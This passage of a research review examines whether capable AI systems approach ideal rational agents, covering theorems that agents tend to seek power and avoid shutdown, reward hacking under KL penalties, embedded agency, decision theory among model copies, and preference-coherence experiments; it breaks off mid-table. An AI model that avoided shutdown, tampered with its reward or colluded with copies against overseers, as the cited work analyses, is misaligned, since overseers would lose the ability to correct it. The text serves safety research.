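Researchers have begun to let language models revise themselves in limited ways. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. In each of 54 runs, a model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. The two Claude models stopped on their own in every run, whereas GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. GPT-4o made about 100 revisions in one extended run. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the revisions.

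This is mildly reassuring, but Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not whether the models' behaviour stayed the same. The same unchanged network also wrote every version of the prompts. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different written values and could revise them as they worked. On a preliminary reading, the statements became longer and more specific to the task. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was a third as large as when the values were fixed, so the values that people originally wrote seem to have mattered less.

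### Conclusions that do not need a perfect optimiser

Some conclusions about perfectly rational agents also hold for imperfect ones, such as the theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which first set out the theorem, used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents and left learned policies to future work. Turner and Tadepalli then showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the result doesn't require optimal policies.

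They use the game *Pac-Man*. The player can run into a ghost and die, or escape and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. There are six ways to do this, and we can count how many of them make each decision rule favour escape:

| Decision rule | Escape more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
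| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring better outcomes | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ignore the values and choose at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

None of the rules favours death more often than escape. Turner and Tadepalli explain this with a property they call *retargetability*. As in the earlier corridor with three rooms, swapping values turns each assignment that favours death into two that favour escape. In general, if each setting that favours one group of outcomes can be turned into $n$ settings that favour another group, with no overlaps, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour the second group. This result doesn't apply to a player that runs into the ghost whatever the values are, because that player isn't retargetable.

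The result holds because there are more ways to survive than to die. It doesn't require the player to be nearly rational, since even a player that seeks the worst outcome shows the same tendency. But a system must be able to reach the other outcomes. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning method called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for collecting items can't make it leave. A method that explores better can be redirected to other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, which would make the tendency stronger as AI improves.

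They also make a conjecture close to the third step of the limit argument. If a series of decision rules approaches a rule with this tendency, they expect the rules in the series to have it too from some point on, under mild conditions. The conjecture is easy to see when the final rule is never indifferent between the two groups of outcomes. A given set of values can be shuffled in only finitely many ways, so a close enough approximation will agree with the final rule about all of them. How close it must be depends on how narrowly the final rule prefers one group to the other. The task also stays the same while the errors shrink, which is the favourable order of limits.

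The theorem still counts possible settings, so it faces the earlier objection that counting goals doesn't tell us which goal a machine will have.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly answer that objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by counting only the goals that training could have produced. They assume that a trained agent learns some goal under which everything it did in training was optimal. Many goals may meet that condition, as with the maze network and its green doors. In the video game *CoinRun*, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

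Suppose the agent then enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down or carry on. It collects the reward for shutting down only once, but if it carries on, it can return to any one of $n$ states and collect that state's reward repeatedly. If shutting down is still the best choice, its reward must be larger than the reward for any of these states. Swapping it with the reward for one of them lets the agent collect the larger reward repeatedly, so the agent avoids shutdown. Neither state came up in training, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore gives $n$ that oppose it, and at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour carrying on. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

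Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that no reward is negative, and that the agent gives future reward enough weight for repeated visits to a state to matter. The agent also can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The random choice seems the weakest of these assumptions, because training favours some solutions over others and developers try to influence which. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that has practised shutting down, since the shutdown state has to be new to the agent. The agent's goal may differ from the one its designers intended, but the proof assumes that the agent pursues it optimally. The theorem therefore extends the earlier result only to trained agents that make no mistakes in pursuing their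 goals.

The philosophical paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies another limit on such predictions. It accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that in many situations this doesn't help us predict an agent's choice, because no option clearly gives the agent more power than the others. The usefulness of power is a better guide when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It is also relatively clear that an agent has more power if it carries on than if it shuts down for good, at least if it can do nothing once it is off.

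### Staying close to a trusted model

Theory about ideal agents can also warn engineers of a problem to look for in real systems. The reward used to train a language model is never exactly what its developers want, so they penalise the model for straying too far from the *base model*, the version trained only to predict human text. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is than the base model to behave in a given way, averaged over the trained model's behaviour. With a limit of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a model can always do something that the base model would do about once in 22,000 times, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

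Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask how well this works if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of people we trust. Like AIXI, the imitator gives more weight to simpler computable accounts of how these people act. One account is that they behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event occurs, both this account and the ordinary one predict the same behavior, so the data can't count against it. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent had the same difficulty with threats that lie in the future.

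The strange account starts out less probable only because it takes a longer program to describe. Suppose the extra instructions take 20 bits. The imitator then gives the strange behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million when the event occurs, and a trained agent can adopt it for at most 20 bits of divergence, or about 14 nats. It pays this once, however long it goes on behaving that way. In general, Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy $\pi$ earns close to the maximum reward while its divergence from the imitator $\xi$, in bits, is less than

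$$K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d.$$

Here $K$ is again the length of the shortest program, $U$ is the reward function, $E$ is the new event, $s$ is a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and $d$ is a small constant.

More data about the trusted people hardly helps, because it rules out only events that have already happened. The complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Whether the policy is dangerous depends on whether maximising the reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, for instance if an agent could get the most reward by tampering with the reward itself.

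To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained agents to play the teacher in a conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, was the base model and also played the student. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies was, and the agent received this score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

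The agents learned to say nothing, because the student was often silent when the teacher was, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. They used most of their divergence budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing added very little divergence. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent. This suggests that developers should limit the divergence over a whole conversation, not the average per token.

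A language model compared pairs of conversations and judged the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents had moved further from human behaviour than their distance from the base model suggested.

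The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can easily turn a predictive model towards simple behaviour that would be rare in people. It doesn't show that the best way to earn reward will generally be simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The reward was crude, and they tested only one base model, which is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

### Other errors, and pessimism as a remedy

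Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can also fail, depending on how rare extreme errors in the reward are. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 1,000 points. An agent that gives such answers one time in 100 gains about 10 points on average with a divergence of only 0.04 nats. If one answer in 100 million is instead overrated by a million points, the agent can gain the same 10 points with about a six-hundredth of the divergence. With such *heavy-tailed* errors, an agent can earn any amount of reward while staying as close as you like to the base model and being no more useful than that model.

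If extreme errors are much rarer and are independent of an answer's true quality, relaxing the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. So two reward models that look equally accurate on ordinary answers can lead to opposite results when an agent optimises hard. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, meaning that extreme scores were very rare. But they warn that future reward models may differ and that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

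Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It assigns each action the lowest probability found in any sufficiently plausible account of the trusted people. If three accounts give an action 10%, 5% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0%, and an agent with a finite KL budget can never take it. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people themselves. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator. An agent that avoids everything people might never do could also miss some of the benefits of superhuman ability.

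Pessimism about the reward is easier to try. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that agents did much better with the KL penalty than without it when the reward model was an ordinary one, but did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies pessimism to a version of AIXI. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. If $L$ is 1,000, even a 1% chance of getting $-L$ forever outweighs any possible gain. Whenever the agent's expectations fall below a set level, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often.

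Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that when it acts for itself, it will not be the first to trigger any event that a short enough program can detect. Apart from the mentors' interventions, it is an ordinary maximiser of expected reward, so its safety comes from what it believes and when it gives up control. No computer can run it exactly, so engineers who built an approximation would have to check whether these guarantees still held.

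## What does the ideal leave out about machines that are finite and part of the world?

The definition of perfect rationality ignores two facts about real machines. Thinking takes time, during which the world keeps changing, and a machine is a physical object that people can damage, copy or rebuild. Each fact can change which behaviour is best, rather than just making real machines slightly worse than the ideal.

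### The best program instead of the best action

The chess program that finds the right move far too late could try to manage its own thinking by stopping when more thought isn't worth the time. But Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to think about also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. They avoid this regress by asking which program the designer should install.

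Write $V$ for the average utility achieved in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, $M$ for the machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ for the programs it can run. The perfectly rational policy and the bounded-optimal program are then

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f,\mathbf{E}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

The first maximises over all policies, including ones no machine could carry out in time, while the second maximises over programs that $M$ can run and takes their running time into account. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one would get the best average results in tournaments. So a bounded-optimal chess program exists, even if nobody ever identifies it.

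Their main example is a machine that sorts mail by reading the zip codes. It has several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to sort the current one using the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or reject it if none has.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. One network takes 2 seconds and reads 40% of letters correctly, another takes 5 seconds and reads 60%, and a third takes 7 seconds and reads 70%. The machine would sort these shares of its letters correctly:

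| Program | On this machine | On a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 7-second network only | 21% | 45.5% |
| 2-second network, then 5-second network | 38% | 49% |
| 2-second network, then 7-second network | 35% | 52.5% |

The second program is best for the slower machine, and the third is best for the faster one. A perfectly rational agent would have no use for the quick, inaccurate network on either machine, because it would read every letter as well as possible the moment the letter arrived. In Russell and Subramanian's own simulation, with 40 networks and about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

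A standard that changes with every new processor makes it hard to prove anything general. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare sorting algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in speed. Russell and Subramanian do the same. A program $l$ is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there is a constant $k$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and all sufficiently complex environments,

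$$V^*(l,\,kM,\,n,\,\mathbf{E}) \;\ge\; V^*(l',\,M,\,n,\,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here $V^*$ is a program's worst result in environments of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine running $k$ times faster. In other words, the program is basically sound if all it needs is a faster machine.

This looser standard allows for programs whose deadline isn't known in advance. Such a program runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, and so on. Suppose a program designed for the real deadline takes $t$ seconds. The first deadline in the sequence that is at least $t$ seconds is less than $2t$, and running every procedure up to and including that one takes less than $4t$. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

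### Players that cannot count to the end

The ideal can also mislead us about how finite agents treat each other. Suppose two players play exactly 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and both know this. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Both players defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since the last round is already settled, they have nothing to protect in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For players with unlimited computation, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by abandoning alone) is for both to defect throughout, which gives each 100 points instead of 300.

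Russell and Subramanian call this troubling, and contrast it with a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman, who proved that if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. In the simplest case, a machine with 50 states can't count to 100, so it can't plan to defect only in the last round, and if it defects earlier, its opponent can punish it. The theorem also covers players with far more memory.

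Defecting throughout is still an equilibrium for finite players, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will cooperate. But someone who studied only unlimited players would wrongly conclude that finite players can't cooperate in equilibrium. The order of limits matters, as it did for errors that accumulate, because enough extra memory removes the cooperative equilibrium and making the game long enough restores it.

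### How much of the architecture returns

The definition of bounded optimality includes some of the design details that the limit argument set aside. An analyst needs to know the machine's speed, its memory and which programs it can run, though not which program it is running. In the asymptotic version, constant-factor differences in speed don't matter either. Russell and Subramanian speculate that the best designs will be stable over a fairly wide range of machines, as long as the machine is neither tiny nor powerful enough to compute the ideal action directly.

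Predicting what a bounded-optimal machine will do is much harder, though. They expect the details of the best designs to be "rather arcane", and expect learning to find many of them. They also suspect, but have not proved, that a program that computes the ideal action too slowly is a poor starting point for a bounded-optimal one. If so, machines that make better use of their hardware will not necessarily become more like the perfectly rational agent. This matters for Omohundro's forecast, which, read strictly, predicts only bounded optimality.

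Results that rule out an incentive still hold after this change, since they apply to every policy and so to every program. Predictions of what an agent will do are less reliable, because a real agent's thinking uses time and resources, which creates incentives that the ideal agent lacks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's policy takes no account of the agent's own computation, and so ignores the computation saved by doing a piece of work once and reusing the result. An agent with unlimited computation has no need for notes, shortcuts or extra computers to think with, but a real machine might go to great lengths to get them. The common worry that AI systems will seek computing power to think better therefore concerns machines that fall short of the ideal.

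### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the second omission with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and may meet copies of herself. AIXI is like Alexei, and real machines are *embedded agents* like Emmy.

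AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses, because those are all computable and it isn't. A cleverer design wouldn't avoid this, because no computer program can eventually learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. If one could, another program could run it, look at each prediction and output the opposite bit. The output would be a computable sequence on which the first program was always wrong.

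An embedded agent has the opposite problem. It is too small to store even one complete description of the world, so the truth is not among its hypotheses, and Bayesian learning can behave badly. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent thinks it must land heads either one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the agent will keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. AIXI would still predict almost as well as any computable predictor even if the world were not computable, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known guarantees about its actions require the truth to be among its hypotheses.

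### Damage and self-change

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI assumes nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. It is like the ignorant chess player, which expected to keep playing well whatever it did to itself. Suppose a technician is about to rewire AIXI's computer so that it will always choose the left-hand door. AIXI evaluates the rewiring as if it will still choose the best door afterwards, so it has no reason to object. For the same reason, it wouldn't avoid a blow that was going to ruin its judgement, so its failure to object only resembles corrigibility.

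The ideal agent can reason about its own end in a limited way. Some of the programs that serve as its hypotheses stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that a reward maximiser treats death in this sense as equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. If its rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally makes no difference to behaviour, but here it makes death the best outcome, so the agent seeks it.

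Surviving danger also makes AIXI more confident that there is no danger. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: that it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and that it has none. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the first hypothesis a probability of about 11%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. Only its death could be strong evidence for the first hypothesis, and it can't learn from that. It may keep believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it, but only if it never tries it.

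Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that engineers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in other ways. The proposal also depends on interpreting the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* offers another interpretation, that the missing probability reflects ignorance about what comes next, and reports no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death.

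Self-improvement is also a problem, because the theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goals assumes that the agent knows exactly what every change to itself would do. An embedded agent can't know this about a successor more intelligent than itself. It has to trust the successor, much as a driver planning a route through a new city trusts himself to handle each turn of the wheel later. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent is inconsistent if it trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves. If it trusts its future self without a reason, it may put a task off forever, because it always trusts itself to do it later. In 2019, the known solutions covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result.

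Even a simple choice becomes puzzling when an agent can reason about its own code. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent choosing between $5 and $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to, takes the $5 if it proves that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It would then take the $5 and get $5, so the first part of the statement would be true. The second part would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore show that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can show this can also prove the statement. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

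Demski and Garrabrant use this mistake, which they don't expect real machines to make, to show that we lack a good account of how an agent inside the world should evaluate an action it won't take. AIXI avoids the problem because its actions come from outside the world it models.

### What a perfect reasoner must already know

Perfect rationality also rules out uncertainty about mathematics. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who hasn't worked it out might reasonably give a 10% chance to its being a 7. But suppose it is a 7. That fact then follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require

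$$\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B),$$

so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. This property is *logical omniscience*. No real machine has it, and the difference matters for self-improvement. A machine could read every line of a successor's code and still be unsure what the successor would do.

*Logical induction* replaces logical omniscience with a standard a computer can meet. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner has to assign probabilities to statements before the process reaches them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Their criterion requires, roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

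Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every digit. A trader could sell one share per digit and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents. After 1,000 digits the trader would be about $400 ahead, and the profits would keep growing. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, assuming that no efficient method predicts the digits better. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument. If an efficient method can find a pattern in mathematics, a trader can use it to profit, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern.

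The logical induction criterion is a weaker form of the demand that nobody should be able to offer an agent bets it is sure to lose. Its limit is also of a different kind, in which a single reasoner's beliefs become consistent as it thinks for longer. At any finite time, the reasoner may still contradict itself and lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion, but they call it impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, its guarantees may take extremely long to apply, and it doesn't decide what to think about.

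### Two theories of the best choice

Suppose two copies of an AI agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should judge an action by what it causes. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news. If one copy cooperates, the other almost certainly does too, so both cooperate and get 3.

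If $s$ is what the other player does, the two theories value an action $a$ at

$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,u(a,s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s \Pr(s \mid a)\,u(a,s).$$

The players don't have to be exact copies. If the other player's choice matches the agent's with probability $p$, the evidential value is $3p$ for cooperating and $5-4p$ for defecting, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above about 0.71. Under the causal theory, the agent should defect even if $p$ is 1.

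Demski and Garrabrant describe a third option, *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. In their example, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability $p$ that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses only 25 cents. So before drawing, she would commit to hiding even a low card. This theory works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, which an embedded agent can't do.

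As with the puzzle of the two boxes, "perfect rationality" does not determine what an agent will do until someone chooses a decision theory. The choice could matter for control because a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and whether those copies cooperate with each other against their overseers might depend on which theory their behaviour fits.

### Repairs to the ideal

Defenders of AIXI have never offered it as a program to run. Hutter calls it more a formal definition than an algorithm, and Catt argues that theorems about it can guide practical work. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly explain how to build a modern engine. Demski and Garrabrant accept in general that a theorist may study a model nobody could run in order to understand something that also occurs in practical systems. But they add that what makes a model impossible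 to run can also make it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. We can learn from AIXI about the part of intelligence that resembles Bayesian learning, but much less about how a machine would treat its own copies, successors or off switch, which are central questions for control.

Recent work in universal AI has tried to treat the agent as part of its world, most directly by having AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter studied this variant, called joint AIXI, in a very simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent. They proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never properly learns this pattern. If the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, however, it learns any deterministic computable environment whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences that prevent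 it from learning properly.

Other repairs use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each could predict the other exactly, neither could settle on a choice. The oracle avoids such contradictions by answering at random, so each player correctly expects the other to be equally likely to show heads or tails. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this device to define a class of strategies that includes all computable ones and the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the class other players use. Ideal agents can then include each other among the hypotheses they consider. A computer can approximate these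 strategies as closely as you like, but it cannot calculate how close it has come.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this with agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent itself. A universe in which two agents run the same program takes fewer bits to describe than one in which they run different programs, so these agents, which prefer simpler hypotheses, expect others to resemble them. They therefore reason evidentially and can cooperate with their copies. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as interventions from outside, which is closer to the causal theory. So embedding the agent in its world can change which actions it chooses, and a theorem about the original AIXI may not hold for the embedded version.

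Genewein and colleagues say that this work addresses AIXI's inability to see itself as part of its environment or to consider other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach based on reflective oracles, but they see a serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computation. Such an agent has no need to become a better thinker, so they leave open how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

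## Have AI systems become more coherent as they have become more capable?

Today's AI systems are far from perfectly rational, but researchers can check whether more capable systems come closer. They have looked for four kinds of evidence. A system's preferences might be consistent, so that all its choices fit one ranking. Its mistakes might be systematic rather than random. It might keep working towards a goal despite setbacks. And it might protect that goal from people who want to change it or switch the system off.

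A system can have some of these properties without the others. An assistant that books flights could rank every flight consistently but give up when a website crashes. It could search all night for the cheapest ticket but stop as soon as its user told it to. It could also make a systematic error, booking the same overpriced airline every time only because it misreads that airline's prices. People who worry about controlling AI care most about persistence and self-protection, but consistency in answering questions is easier to measure.

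Some researchers also measure capability by a model's score on a general knowledge test, some by its size, and some by comparing a single model at different points in its training. If the limit argument is a forecast, coherence should keep rising with all of these measures until little inconsistency is left, whereas if it is only a claim about direction, coherence just has to tend upwards.

### Asking models what they prefer

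The best-known evidence for rising coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They listed 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made language models choose between two at a time. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and concentrated on pairs where the model's preference seemed nearly even or that included outcomes they had rarely compared. The 23 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, all released by the end of 2024.

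A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict how often the model will pick $x$ over $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The bell curve then turns $z$ into a probability, which is 50% when $z$ is 0 and approaches 100% as $z$ grows. For example, if one outcome has an average of 1 and another an average of 0.4, each with a variance of 0.18, the model should pick the first 84% of the time. The researchers chose the averages and variances that best fitted some of a model's answers, then checked whether these predicted the rest. Every policy maximises some utility function, but a model could still fail this test because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance.

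| What they tested | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|
| Circular preferences among three outcomes | Rarer, and below 1% for the largest models |
| Whether one utility function predicts new choices | Predictions more accurate |
| Whether a gamble is worth the average of its possible results | Closer to the average |
| Whether situations are valued for what they lead to | Closer fit |
| Whether free-form answers name the option with the highest utility | More often, and over 60% of the time for the largest models |

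A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, so a rate below 1% is far below chance. The result for gambles held even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the value it gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the values it gave to individual candidates winning, weighted by its estimates of their chances. Models that scored higher on the knowledge test tended to have smaller errors in such cases, with a correlation of about −0.68.

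These results support the limit argument as a tendency. They support the forecast less well, because even the largest models often failed to act on their own rankings. When asked which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, they named the one they ranked highest somewhat more than 60% of the time, whereas a perfect maximiser would always name it.

On one measure, more capable models were further from the ideal. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. As models became more capable, their choices fitted a *hyperbolic* curve better and an exponential one worse. Exponential discounting takes off the same percentage for every month of delay, which keeps choices consistent over time. In hyperbolic discounting, the percentage shrinks as the delay grows, so choices can reverse as time passes. Suppose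 a sum due in $n$ months is worth its face value divided by $1 + 0.1n$. Then $1,000 now beats $1,500 in six months, which is worth about $938. But $1,500 in eighteen months, worth about $536, beats $1,000 in twelve, worth about $455. An agent with these preferences would choose the $1,500, then switch to the $1,000 a year later, and someone could charge it for both decisions.

Mazeika and colleagues point out that people also tend to discount hyperbolically. Models that predict human text better may therefore reproduce this human inconsistency better. The models' utilities also grew more similar to one another as capability increased, which the researchers suspect is due to overlapping training data. Perfect rationality wouldn't explain this similarity, because a perfectly rational agent can have any goals.

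### Do the preferences survive a change of format?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept the same preferences when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them, relabelled the options, and placed them inside long software-engineering logs. The utilities estimated from the different versions correlated strongly, so the preferences don't depend on one wording.

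The order of the options did sometimes matter. GPT-4o, choosing between $3,000 and a car, picked whichever option was labeled A. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and it chose the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They count such cases as 50–50, which makes utility functions fit a wide range of models better.

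But a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes would produce the same answers. Distinguishing a gap from indifference would require testing whether a small change, such as an extra $100, created a preference, and the three sums in the example are too far apart for that. Counting every such case as indifference therefore assumes that the models' preferences are complete, which is part of what the study is meant to test.

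All the checks on wording also kept the same format, a choice between two described outcomes. Bigger changes seem to matter more. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet they say the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. In a later experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, and its answer switched between A and B on almost every attempt. The question isn't typical, because the researchers picked it for how much the answers varied. But the result shows that a fairly capable model can lack a settled preference about its own disconnection, one of the preferences that matter most for control.

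### The hot mess hypothesis

That experiment belongs to a line of work that predicts the opposite trend. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that entities become less coherent as they become more intelligent, so that a very intelligent machine would be a "hot mess" rather than a single-minded maximiser. Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a survey of 15 people, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues recount in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). Four people listed 60 machine-learning models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

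The survey recorded impressions, which might be misleading. A worm does so few things that one goal seems to explain them all, whereas a government does thousands of things, and many of them make the news because they conflict. The worm might look just as inconsistent if it had as many choices to make.

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced impressions with measurements. They split a model's error into two parts:

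$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer to a question is A and the only tempting wrong answer is B. With one of the scoring rules they use, three models would get these scores:

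| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
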